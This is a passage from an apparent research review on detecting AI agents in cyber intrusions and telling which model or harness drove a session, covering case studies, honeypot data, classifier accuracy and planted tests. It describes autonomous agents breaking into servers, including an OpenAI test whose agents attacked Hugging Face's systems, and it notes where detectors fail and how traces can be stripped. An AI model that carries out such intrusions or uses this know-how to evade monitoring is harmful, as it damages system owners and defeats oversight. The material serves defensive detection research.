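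Hugging Face was right that agents were responsible, and its guess about a security-research harness was close. But neither of its suggestions about the model was right. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse such tasks, so nobody had needed to bypass a commercial service's safeguards. The main model also wasn't available to the public in any form, so a classifier trained only on released models couldn't have identified it.

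The disclosure also refers to an attacker throughout, which would lead most readers to imagine a person with a plan. OpenAI had set the agents a test and had not intended them to attack anyone, but it would have been almost impossible to tell this from the actions on Hugging Face's servers.

### Exposed files and a review of ten campaigns

The DeepSeek and Hermes Agent campaign tried to break into more than 400 targets. The agent exposed the campaign by accidentally starting a file server in its own home folder, which made its files public. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that the researchers could read the instructions going to the model.

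Breached.company adds that the folder also held the shell history, and that Unit 42 found the operation through the exposed files, not by detecting an attack. Formatting signs played no part in the identification. Records like these could still help test such signs, because they show both what the model was told and which commands ran. Researchers could check how many of the signs appear in commands known to come from an agent.

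In their November review, Dekel and Fakterman looked at traces in the victims' systems. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises their findings from more than ten campaigns between July and September. In each campaign, the attackers planted a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a web server, and then handed over to an agent.

Every campaign had section headings of the form `===[Title]===`, close to the second style in Sysdig's case of 29 May. The agents also wrote unusually detailed comments, and in more than half the campaigns the scripts contained notes explaining what the agents were doing and why. Two companies found similar separators, which is some evidence that agents use them habitually. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had chosen the campaigns without regard to formatting, since using headings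 to identify agents would make headings more common in the campaigns they chose.

Unit 42 also compared the median gap between commands, which was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a comparison with a human. But the comparison would be circular if the researchers used the change in speed to decide when the agent had taken over.

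The figures also don't apply directly to other intrusions. The gaps that Clark prints for 10 May have a median of 15.5 seconds, closer to Unit 42's figure for people than to its figure for agents. Part of the difference may arise because Clark gives one time for each block of commands, while a log that timed every command would include many very short gaps within blocks. An investigator who used Unit 42's 1.4 seconds as a threshold would have to measure gaps the way Unit 42 did.

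Even in these campaigns, a person set the objectives and made the main decisions, such as telling the agent to target a payment system. The headings and the speed could show when an agent was working, but not how closely someone was directing it. Faisal also reports that the agents wrote new attack code for each target, which makes it harder to link an attack to a known group.

### ARTEX and traces from the harness

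ARTEX is a framework for penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. Its developer released it as open-source software in July 2026. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and several agents turn it into commands. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that criminals and other attackers had been using it since at least August. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies and modified versions still circulate.

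Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Google's incident-response company Mandiant, treats ARTEX as one of a group of similar frameworks behind recent "machine-speed intrusions". *ARTEX Intrusions*, by the security company Huntress, lists more specific traces: more than 270 commands in an hour, strings containing "zz", and leaked intent IDs, which are presumably labels the framework gives its tasks.

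The speed is weak evidence because a script can easily exceed 270 commands an hour, or one every 13 seconds. The strings and IDs are more distinctive. Matching fixed text failed between Sysdig's two cases because the separators changed, but it may work for ARTEX if the framework inserts the same text whichever model is running. But anyone with a copy of the code can remove that text, and the modified versions may already differ.

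These traces would identify the harness but not the model. The FBI says ARTEX can use Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi. Investigators learned which models attackers prefer from ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, where DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common. Information about the model also came from the attackers' side in Unit 42's earlier case.

*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a report by the security company CrowdStrike on a single operator who directed ARTEX agents against more than 200 organisations. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens. A victim's logs wouldn't contain that figure, so CrowdStrike presumably had some access to the attacker's or the provider's records. Even so, it identified only one of the two models involved, DeepSeek, and knew the other just as a commercial model.

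An ARTEX trace also doesn't show whether the activity was authorised. The developer said the tool was for permitted testing within an agreed scope, and a company that hired testers to use it could find the same strings in its logs as a company under attack.

| Case | Signs cited | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, 10 May | Five formatting signs, planning comment, apparently guessed table, reused values | None known |
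| Sysdig, 29 May | Labelled results, test of the delivery method, adaptation to results, response to a planted instruction | None known |
| Hugging Face, July | More than 17,000 events, short-lived sandboxes, moving control channel, apparent research harness | Yes: OpenAI's acknowledgement and METR's investigation |
| Unit 42, DeepSeek and Hermes Agent | None needed: exposed configuration files, instructions to the model and shell history | No outside check known, but direct evidence from the attacker's own files |
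| Unit 42, November review | Section headings, detailed comments, reasoning notes, 1.4-second median gap | None known for the campaigns as a group |
| ARTEX intrusions | More than 270 commands in an hour, "zz" strings, leaked intent IDs | Attackers' installations confirm that they use ARTEX, but not that every matching intrusion involved it |

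## Telling an agent from a person and from a script

Investigators in these cases cited speed, adaptation and formatting as signs of an agent. Each is evidence against a person or a fixed script, but none rules out both.

| Evidence | Person typing | Fixed script | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands come faster than anyone can type | Counts against | Fits | Fits, up to a point |
| The next step suits an unexpected result | Fits | Counts against | Fits |
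| Caps and labels on output | Possible, but rarely needed | Fits some scripts | Fits |

An agent fits all three rows, but so can a person who runs scripts. Someone might launch a fast scanner, take time to read its results, and then launch another. The session would show both speed and adaptation, with no model involved. The best evidence against this explanation is a sensible response only seconds after a surprising result.

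Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, describes a session that illustrates the table. Amazon Web Services (AWS) set up a decoy server offering fake tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. The intruder asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading their descriptions, picked the one that returned cloud credentials. Within ten seconds it had tried the credentials and opened a second connection. It went on to carry out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. AWS attributes the session to an agent.

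A person couldn't read the descriptions and choose a tool in 348 milliseconds without help, but that is also very fast for a model. When Xu and Li gave eight models a reading question about a text of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, the median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. The tool descriptions may have been much shorter, and some models are faster, but a program that searched the list for the word "credentials" would explain the speed more easily. The later pace, one action every eight seconds on average, would suit a model, a script with pauses or a quick typist entering short commands.

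AWS had invented the tools, so the intruder couldn't have known their names in advance. That counts against a script with a fixed list of requests, but not against one that searches for keywords. The lack of syntax errors counts against a person typing live, but a well-tested script wouldn't make any either. An agent is plausible, but a script with a few search rules is still possible.

### What 56 calls in 141 milliseconds can show

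Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* covers an intrusion that Elastic describes as AI-run. The intrusion involved eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. The calls in the title are requests to Amazon's cloud services, and they came about 2.5 milliseconds apart.

Ordinary code must have sent that burst of calls, perhaps over several connections at once. The calls came too fast for a person to have entered each one by hand. They also came too fast for a model to have chosen them one at a time, because a model would normally need longer than the whole burst to read one result and choose the next call. A model may have written the code a moment earlier or started a ready-made tool with a single tool call, or a person may have launched a scanner. The burst would look the same in each case, so its speed doesn't show whether a model or a person started it.

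The pauses between bursts are more useful. If one burst uses a name or permission that first appeared in the previous burst's results, something must have processed those results, and the length of the pause limits what could have done so. Ten milliseconds is enough time for code but not for a typical model. Ten seconds is enough for a model, and ten minutes is enough for a person too.

Elastic's detection rule for such bursts raises a low-severity alert when one identity uses the AWS command-line program to make more than five different kinds of information-gathering call within ten seconds. The low severity is suitable because these bursts can have innocent causes. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* lists several, including inventory scripts, security scanners and Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud systems automatically. Elastic advises investigators to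 check whether the identity belongs to known automation and whether the calls match a familiar workflow, neither of which depends on how fast the calls were.

### Slow scripts and slow agents

A slow session may still come from a script. SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield (Cowrie) Honeypot Stats and When Sessions Disconnect* covers 1.2 million sessions on six honeypots, decoy systems that attract intruders and record what they do. Of these sessions, 461,561 contained exactly 22 commands, and nearly all of those included the same password-changing step. They probably came from one script or a few closely related ones, but they lasted anywhere from 1.6 to 233 seconds.

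Agents can be slower or faster than people. On Xu and Li's shopping site, the median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 seconds for scripts. In Unit 42's intrusions, commands came much faster once an agent took over from a person.

The type of work probably explains much of the difference. A shopper can click as soon as the right product appears, whereas someone attacking a server has to read the output, decide what to do and type a command. A timing cutoff that separates people from agents in one setting could therefore label people as agents and agents as people in another. Xu and Li also consider timing unreliable because it is easy to alter.

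Even among agents attacking the same target, speed depends on the equipment. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attacks by agents using various models. Some models went for a website's database and others for a file of credentials, but both groups took about 30 seconds, most of it spent on the models' computing and the opening network scans. The paper warns against assuming that all AI attackers take 30 seconds, since a different harness, network or model speed could change the time. It recommends looking for the move from one phase of an attack to the next instead of particular commands.

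### Reacting to the unexpected

Scripts can gather a lot of information without being able to use it. *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2025) gives the example of linPEAS, a script that searches a Linux computer for weaknesses. Such scripts follow fixed rules, so they may miss a program in an unusual folder. They also can't read a stored email, notice that it contains a password and try that password elsewhere. An intruder who does all this within a few seconds is unlikely to be a fixed script or an unaided person.

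An obvious failure to adapt can be just as informative. In the SANS data, 21,446 sessions ended with this command:

```
cat /proc/uptime 2 > /dev/null | cut -d. -f1
```

The command's author presumably wanted to print how long the computer had been running and discard any errors, but the stray space after the `2` makes the shell discard the result instead. When SANS tried the command on an ordinary Ubuntu system, it produced only an error message. A person or an agent reading that message would probably fix the command, while a script would keep repeating the mistake.

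Repetition doesn't rule out an agent, though. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compares penetration testers who worked alone with others who had a model available. Attack paths tended to repeat when the model configuration was the same. Two of the testers working alone got into the internal network through a gateway running VyOS, a router operating system. No tester with a model got in that way, and only one model tried, after its user explicitly suggested it.

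The change in direction therefore came from the person, although the model carried it out. Someone watching the gateway would have seen a new line of attack but not whose idea it was. In another session, the model proposed a test of the network's routing and the person authorised it.

### A capped command in two-thirds of honeypot sessions

The SANS data also show how badly a simple formatting rule could fail. The most common last command, which ended 813,959 sessions (about 69%), was:

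```
df -h | head -n 2 | awk 'FNR == 2 {print $2;}'
```

Hundreds of thousands of sessions ending with exactly the same command are much more likely to come from a script, even though the command contains `head`, one of the best-known signs of an agent. SANS describes much of its honeypot traffic as repeated bot activity. A rule that treated any use of `head` as evidence of an agent would flag all of these sessions.

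The cap has a different purpose here, because the command lists the computer's disks and keeps the first two lines only to extract the size of the first disk listed. An agent more often puts the cap at the end of a command, which leaves several lines to read. A better rule might therefore ignore caps that pass their output to another program, but it would still flag scripts that list the ten largest folders and would miss agents that extract single values.

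### People and agents on the same websites

The most direct comparisons of people and agents come from websites. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents with 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum on a site built for the experiment. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to each target, while the students' pointers moved continuously. Three agents pasted their text, and three others typed it with average gaps of one to ten milliseconds between keystrokes. Claude's browser extension normally filled in text without typing, but typed when told to.

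Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether a visit came from a person or from one of seven agents. It achieved an F1 of 0.9994 using typing, scrolling and mouse movements. When they added features of the browser and computer, it labelled every test visit correctly. Its false-positive rate was therefore zero, but only about 110 of the test visits were by people. Even if those visits were independent, a classifier with a true false-positive rate of about 2% could easily have made no errors on them.

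The result also depended on training the classifier on the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a new task, its F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, but stayed above 0.93 with browser and computer features included. However, the students used their own computers, while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or in the cloud, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the machines. The experiment also didn't include scripts, whose pointers might jump in the same way as the agents'.

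*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* shows that detectors trained only to separate people from scripts can mistake agents for people. The researchers tested four such detectors on 1,025 sessions by Claude. Three classed between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human, and the fourth classed them all as scripts. Once the researchers added a category for agents, their detectors found every agent in the test data, with no false positives, in all 30 runs.

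That comparison has its own weaknesses. The scripts were simulated, and the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, while the agents had done other tasks, such as filling in forms and reading Wikipedia. Agent detection remained perfect when the researchers removed the measurements most closely tied to the task, so the difference in tasks probably doesn't explain the whole result.

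The same experiment shows why a catch rate means little without a false-positive rate. A detector that relied only on the straightness of the pointer's path caught every agent, but it also labelled every session by a person or script as an agent.

Xu and Li's experiment is the only one of the three in which people, working scripts and agents did the same tasks. None of their four classifiers labelled a person as an agent. The logistic regression described earlier labelled 13% of script visits as agents, and another classifier did about as badly. The other two never labelled a script as an agent, although one missed seven of the 216 agent visits.

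### Commits and pull requests

Coding projects provide much larger samples. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from people and from five coding agents. With the agents' names and other explicit signs of their identity removed, its detector had an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample. If it mistook people for agents as often as it mistook agents for people, it would wrongly flag about 11% of people's pull requests. Some of those flags could be correct, because at least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests disclosed the use of an agent.

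Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested detectors on individual commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history. They kept agents at their actual share of the test data, about 6%. The best AUROC was 0.859, but at most 33% of any detector's flags were correct, so each raised at least two false alarms for every agent commit it found. At that precision, a detector that caught half of the agents' commits would wrongly flag about 6% of people's commits.

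Agents were harder to detect when they were missing from the detector's training data. When Horikawa and colleagues left out Claude Code, a detector using word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.524 on Claude Code's commits, barely better than guessing.

Both studies found that most of the useful evidence was in the text describing a code change rather than the code itself. In a typical project, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. An investigator looking at an intrusion has no commit messages. The nearest equivalent is the explanatory comments that some agents add to their commands, which are much shorter and often absent.

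| Study | People | Scripts | Agents | Evidence used | Best result | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 546 visits | None | About 7,000 visits | 50 behavioural and 418 browser features | F1 of 1.0000 | None in the test |
| *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* | 1,025 sessions | 1,025 simulated sessions | 1,025 sessions | 17 behavioural and 7 browser features | F1 of 1.000 for agents | None in the test |
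| Xu and Li | 72 visits | 432 visits | 216 visits | 40 browser and behavioural features | 100% accuracy; average of 95.8% over four classifiers | No people; 0–13% of scripts |
| Ghaleb | 6,618 pull requests | None | 33,580 pull requests | Descriptions, commit messages, code and behaviour | F1 of 0.89 | About 11%, if errors were even |
| Horikawa and colleagues | 7.7 million commits | None | 169,761 commits | Messages, size of change and code | AUROC of 0.859 | At least two for every correct flag |

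### What earlier work on shell commands suggests

Happe and colleagues also compared people and models at the command line, though they measured success, not style. They gave models Linux machines that each had one weakness that would let an ordinary user gain full control. GPT-4-Turbo exploited between 33% and 83% of the weaknesses, depending on how much help it had, while professional penetration testers exploited 75%. The sample was small. The percentages fit about twelve machines, so one more success would raise a score by about eight points. Happe and colleagues published recordings of the models' runs, so other researchers could count the caps and separators in them.

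Research on recognising people by their commands is much older. In 2001, a team led by the statistician Matthias Schonlau tested ways of detecting masqueraders, people who use someone else's account. The team collected 15,000 commands from each of 50 users and replaced some later blocks of 100 commands with blocks from other people. The most sensitive method detected 69% of the masqueraders' blocks and wrongly flagged 6.7% of genuine ones. Another method wrongly flagged only 1.4% of genuine blocks but detected just 39% of the masqueraders' blocks.

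Someone who ran 1,000 commands a day would produce ten blocks. With a 6.7% error rate on each block, and independent errors, they would set off at least one false alarm on about half of all days. The detectors also learned from 5,000 earlier commands by each user, whereas an investigator may have only a few dozen from a stranger.

Telling agents from people could still be easier than telling one person from another. The 2001 data contained only program names, without the options and punctuation that reveal most tool-use habits. The old error rates therefore don't predict how well a new method would work, but they are a reason to test it carefully.

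### The missing experiment

No public study appears to measure how often capped output, separators and batching occur in matched sessions by people, scripts and agents. Without one, nobody can reliably estimate the false-positive rate of these habits, alone or together.

An experiment to find out would use perhaps 30 tasks on identical servers, some of them routine administration and others authorised attacks. It would need four groups:

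- people working unaided
- people using a chatbot for suggestions
- scripts by authors who knew the task but hadn't seen the server
- agents with a range of models and harnesses.

On half the servers, the researchers would change something after the scripts were complete, such as the location of an important file. They could then measure who recovered from the change and how quickly. They would log the full text and time of every command, and keep a separate record of who or what chose it.

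The researchers would define each habit before looking at the results, including whether to count a cap that feeds another program. They would then report how often each habit and each combination occurred in every group. They should report false-positive rates for people and scripts separately rather than combining them, because a habit may distinguish agents from one group but not the other. If caps appeared in 80% of agent sessions, 5% of human sessions and 60% of script sessions, a cap would be good evidence that the actor was not a person but very weak evidence that it was not a script.

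Any detector would also have to be tested on people, scripts, models and tasks absent from its training data. To be 95% confident that its false-positive rate was below 1%, the researchers would need about 300 independent sessions with no false alarms. Ten sessions by one administrator wouldn't be independent, because they would share that person's habits. The same applies to repeated runs of one script, so the study would need many different people and scripts.

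An easier first step would be to count the habits in existing records, such as TraceLab's agent sessions, honeypot logs and the unaided sessions from *Beyond Automation*. But the people, scripts and agents in those records were doing different jobs, which could explain some of the differences in how they wrote commands.

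## Identifying the model from ordinary activity

In controlled tests, researchers have identified quite accurately which model an agent used, based only on what the agent did while working. But accuracy can drop sharply when an agent does another kind of task or runs in another harness. Most of the methods also rely on the assumption that an agent ran the session.

### From a session to a name

Stylometric attribution means inferring who or what produced something from measurable features of its style. To apply it to actions, a researcher turns each session into a list of numbers. These include counts of command fragments, such as `| head` or `2>&1`, counts of each type of action, such as reading a file or running a test, and measures of the time between actions. The researcher trains a classifier on sessions whose source is known, then uses it to predict the source of a new one.

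Here is a small example with invented numbers. A researcher records many sessions by two models, A and B, and measures three features of each. The "usual variation" is how far a typical session is from its own model's average.

| | Capped outputs per ten commands | Separators per ten commands | Median gap between commands (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, average | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B, average | 2 | 1 | 9 |
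| Usual variation | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| New session | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The classifier divides each difference by the usual variation, so that seconds and counts are comparable, and adds up the results. The new session's distance from model A is 1/2 + 1/1 + 2/2 = 2.5. Its distance from model B is 4/2 + 3/1 + 1/2 = 5.5. The classifier assigns the session to model A because that distance is smaller.

Real classifiers use many more features and learn how much weight to give each. A common choice is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In a closed-set test, though, any classifier still returns the candidate that fits best, even if none fits well.

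### Fourteen models on four web tasks

Lugoloobi and colleagues gave their 14 models the same 1,050 tasks. Two of the four task sets involved answering questions from Wikipedia, and the other two involved finding products on Amazon. Every model ran in the same harness, Midscene.js, which gave it screenshots of each page. Code in the pages recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and moves between pages, and the researchers calculated 41 features from these records. They trained classifiers on half the tasks in each set and tested them on a separate quarter.

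The best classifier, XGBoost, had a macro-F1 of 0.73 to 0.79 on the four sets, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The paper's headline figure of "up to 96%" is the F1 for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. At the other extreme, GLM-4.6V-Flash had an F1 of 0.45 on one of the shopping sets.

The classifier did much better with fewer candidate models. Macro-F1 was about 0.97 with only two and fell steadily as the researchers added more. The classifier also needed a fairly long session. Averaged over the four sets, macro-F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions. Each key press counts as an event, so typing one search could produce a dozen.

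Timing contributed most to the result. On the set of Wikipedia questions the researchers examined most closely, the most influential features were how much the gaps between events varied, the average gap between clicks, and the time before the first action. The agents' actions had less influence, though their influence grew after the researchers added random delays and retrained the classifier.

Because the classifier relied on timing, it may have been partly recognising the computers the models ran on. Nine of the models ran on the researchers' own hardware, and the other five ran on outside services. To test for this, the researchers ran three open-weight models under two serving programs. A classifier trained on one program and tested on the other had a macro-F1 of 0.83 to 0.84, or 0.70 to 0.73 without any timing features, compared with 0.33 for guessing. So the serving program doesn't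 explain the result. But the researchers didn't vary the hardware or its location, and an attacker could run the same model on slower machines or rent it from a busier provider.

The classifier also did more than separate good models from bad ones. A model that fails in the same way each time can be easy to recognise. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model specialised for operating screens, answered only 3% of one set of questions correctly, but the classifier identified it with an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6, which answered 88% correctly.

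### When the task, site or harness changes

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested what happened when the training sessions differed from the test sessions:

| What the classifier learned from | Models | Macro-F1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task set as the test | 14 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.07 |
| The other task set on the same website | 14 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| Both task sets on that website | 14 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.07 |
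| The other website | 14 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |
| The same harness | 6 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.17 |
| The other harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |
| Both harnesses | 6 | 0.74–0.81 | 0.17 |

The questions in both Wikipedia sets required looking through several pages, but training the classifier on one set and testing it on the other cut the average score by a third or more. In some cases, identification failed completely. Qwen3.5-27B was among the easiest models to identify when the classifier was trained and tested on the same set, with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.97, but its scores fell to 0.02 or less when the classifier was trained on the other set.

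Changing the harness hurt identification the most. The second harness, Browser Use, gave models the text of each page as well as a screenshot, and a classifier trained on one harness did no better than chance on the other. This fits the command-line evidence, where moving Claude Opus 4.8 into Claude Code almost eliminated its habit of reading files with `sed -n`.

In the invented example, a change of harness can make the classifier confidently name the wrong model. Suppose model A moves to a harness that shortens output itself and runs every command separately. The model might then cap one output in ten, print no separators and leave a median gap of seven seconds. It would be 8.5 from its own old average but only 2.5 from model B's, so the classifier would name model B.

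Training on both harnesses restored most of the accuracy, which is encouraging for a website that can collect sessions from every popular harness. But the researchers tested this classifier only on the two harnesses it was trained on. An investigator facing a home-made harness would have to use a classifier that was not trained on it, as in the test where the classifier was trained on one harness and applied to the other.

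### Models missing from the training data

For their open-set test, Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model out of the training data at a time and checked whether the classifier could distinguish that model's sessions from those of the 13 in the training data. The AUROC was above 0.60 for most models, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. The best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one set of Wikipedia questions.

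Seed-2.0-Lite, the source of the 96% figure, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets, including 0.38 on one. The classifier tended to rate its sessions there as more familiar than sessions by models it was trained to recognize. A model that is easy to pick out from a list of candidates can evidently still look familiar when it isn't on the list.

This weakness could easily lead investigators to name the wrong model after an intrusion. An unreleased model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. A closed-set classifier would have attributed its activity to some other model, and an open-set classifier of this quality might well have done the same.

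### Trace and the shell commands of attacking agents

The closest published test of command habits is Trace, a method that Murali Ediga and Sudipta Chattopadhyay introduced in 2026. It identifies the model from the shell commands that a penetration-testing agent runs on a honeypot, which is much the same evidence that Sysdig had. Pasquini and colleagues report that Trace identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions, choosing among seven models. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

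This is good evidence that shell commands can distinguish models under constant conditions. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the test was closed-set, that the training and test sessions came from the same distribution, and that there was one attack scenario with no variations in the task.

With a single scenario, a classifier can do well by learning the route each model takes through that target. If one model always starts with the website and another with the login service, their commands will differ even if both format them identically. Those routes might not exist on another target, so the 98% can't be attributed to caps, separators and similar habits without a test on a different target.

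The word "family" also overstates what was tested, because each family contained only one model. The result doesn't show whether Trace would recognise a sibling or successor of a model it had learned. Successive releases can differ a great deal, as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did in their use of `sed -n`. Trace doesn't try to identify the harness, so its score also doesn't show how well it would work with a new one.

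### The order of steps in coding work

Another approach uses the order of actions rather than the wording of commands. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) used public records of ten coding agents fixing problems in software projects. The method reduces each run to a sequence of steps, such as searching, reading, editing and testing, then looks for recurring patterns. It identified the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with a reported 11.1% for guessing. That guessing rate corresponds to nine candidates, so one of the ten agents was probably not in this test.

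With Claude 4, 60% of transitions between steps were from reading one file to reading another, five times the comparison rate. The Moatless harness, running a DeepSeek model, went straight from an edit to submitting its answer at nearly 16 times the comparison rate. Agents based on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were the hardest to tell apart.

Oderinwale then made sure that no task appeared in both the training and test data, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Lugoloobi and colleagues' ordinary tests also used unseen tasks, and in both studies classifiers remained accurate on new tasks of a familiar kind. The large drops that Lugoloobi and colleagues found between task sets occurred when the kind of task changed, whereas Oderinwale's agents were all doing the same kind of work.

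The harness mattered here too. Oderinwale measured how much two agents' mixtures of actions differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference between Claude 3.5 in one harness and Claude 3.5 in another was 0.53, about the same as the 0.52 between generations of one model family. This is an extreme case, because one of the harnesses, Agentless, follows a fixed procedure that averaged 13 steps whether or not it solved the problem. Recognising Agentless from those steps therefore reveals almost nothing about which model it is running.

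Developers also often train one model on the recorded work of another, which can make the two harder to tell apart. In Oderinwale's data, a model trained on runs by Claude 3.7 differed from it by only 0.25, about half the distance between other pairs. An investigator could mistake such a model for the one it learned from, even though a different company may have released it and an attacker may be running it privately.

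*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) uses more detailed features, summarised over six runs at a time: how often an agent uses certain commands, how it recovers from errors, and whether it tests its work before or after the final edit. It leaves out response times, which could identify the server rather than the model, and fits a separate classifier for each harness. However, it gives the agent specially designed tasks. A company checking which model its supplier is really using could do this, but the owner of an attacked server can only analyse what the intruder chose to do.

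### Naming the agent behind a pull request

Code hosting sites offer far more data, though the question there is usually which product wrote a change. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents, using 41 features of the commit messages, descriptions and code. The classifier's F1 score was 97.2%, but this average weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and 65% of them came from OpenAI Codex.

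Weighting greatly affects F1 scores on data like these. A classifier that labelled every pull request "Codex" would have a weighted F1 of 0.51 but a macro-F1 of 0.16. Ghaleb's classifier did far better, but it recognised only 57% of the pull requests by Claude Code, the rarest agent, and misattributed most of the rest to Devin.

Ghaleb's later AgenTag study used the same collection and found that some of the earlier evidence had been misleading. Codex's commit messages are short, with a median of 35 characters. The first study had concluded that they were unusually detailed and multi-line, because the share of multi-line messages was the best feature for recognising Codex. The feature worked because the other agents' messages had more lines, many of which were automatic credits such as "Co-authored-by". Once Ghaleb removed these credits, the average share of multi-line messages fell from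 55% to 2% for GitHub Copilot.

Anyone studying shell commands could make the same two mistakes. They could misread a feature that is useful because an agent rarely does something, or they could mistake text that a harness inserts automatically, such as the marker in Anthropic's sample harness, for a model's habit.

The dataset's compilers could identify Claude Code's pull requests only by the credit line it adds, so a classifier could match their labels by reading that line, without detecting any style. Using text alone, the classifier had an F1 of 0.72 for Claude Code with all such markers present and 0.45 without them. Removing the markers affected results for the other agents much less, and the weighted F1 for all five fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

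AgenTag still performed fairly well when conditions changed. Its macro-F1 on text was 0.81 in the ordinary test, 0.74 on software projects absent from the training data, and 0.75 on pull requests submitted after those it was trained on. It was also better than the browser classifier at detecting an unknown agent, with an average AUROC of 0.84. Given ten labelled examples of the new agent, it could learn to identify that agent too, though its macro-F1 across all five agents was then 0.67.

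Text provided most of the evidence, as it did in telling agents from people. When Ghaleb gave each agent a more equal share of the data, descriptions and commit messages produced a weighted F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.59 for the code. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) identified with 98% accuracy which of six models was talking after a few turns of conversation. Shell logs contain little such text, so Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that require an intruder to write some.

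### How a test can make identification look easier

A classifier uses any difference that separates its training examples, whether or not that difference comes from the model. If every model attacks the same server, the classifier can tell them apart by which files they target rather than by their style. If each model has its own harness, the classifier may identify the harness instead of the model. And if the labels come from text that is included in the classifier's input, it may only be recovering the labels from that text.

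Comparisons of commercial agents make it hard to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) ran three open-source web agents on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so differences among them must come from something other than the choice of model. But the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents each used their own company's model, and the paper treats each as a single package. A classifier could tell these three apart by the model, the harness or the browser, and its accuracy doesn't show which. This may not matter to a website that wants to recognise the Claude agent, but it matters a lot to an investigator who finds Claude running in unfamiliar software.

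Researchers could separate the effects of model, harness and task by running every model in every harness on several kinds of task, then testing the classifier on a new harness and a new kind of task together. None of the studies of ordinary activity described here reports that combined test. Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the task and the harness in separate experiments, and either change alone caused a large drop in performance.

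### Why a model's name is not evidence of an agent

Lugoloobi and colleagues assume an agent is present, so they included no people or ordinary scripts in their data. Trace, as Pasquini and colleagues describe it, also chooses among models. Neither accuracy figure shows what the classifier would do with a person's session.

In the invented example, suppose a person types commands with no caps or separators and a median gap of 12 seconds. The distance is 11.5 from model A and 3.5 from model B, so the classifier identifies the person as model B. These distances differ by 8, while those for the genuine agent session (2.5 and 5.5) differ by only 3, so by this measure the person's result is clearer. Many classifiers report probabilities that add up to 100% across the candidates, so a person who resembles one model slightly and the others not at all can also get a very high score.

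A researcher could have the classifier reject any session too far from every known model. With a limit of 4, the person in the example would still pass as model B. A limit of 3 would exclude the person but also reject more genuine model sessions. The right limit depends on how people and scripts behave, so the researcher would need sessions from both. AgenTag included people's pull requests but trained a separate classifier to tell them from agents' work.

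The differences that make models identifiable can also make agents harder to detect as a group. If one model uses many separators in its commands and another uses hardly any, separators help tell the two apart but are a poor test for agents in general. This may be partly why Horikawa and colleagues' detector performed poorly on an agent it was not trained on.

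## Planted tests that make an agent identify itself

A defender who controls the system can set up a situation in which a model, a script and a person would probably react differently. Otherwise, the defender has to rely on tool-use habits showing up in whatever commands the intruder happens to run. Caps and separators may never appear, and scripts use them too.

Honeypots are a natural place to plant these tests. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that a honeypot has no legitimate users. Any visit is therefore suspicious, and the owner can add tests without disturbing anyone's work. But most visitors to public honeypots are scripts, and a visit alone doesn't show what kind of visitor has arrived, so the owner needs the tests to identify AI agents.

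### Planted instructions and response times

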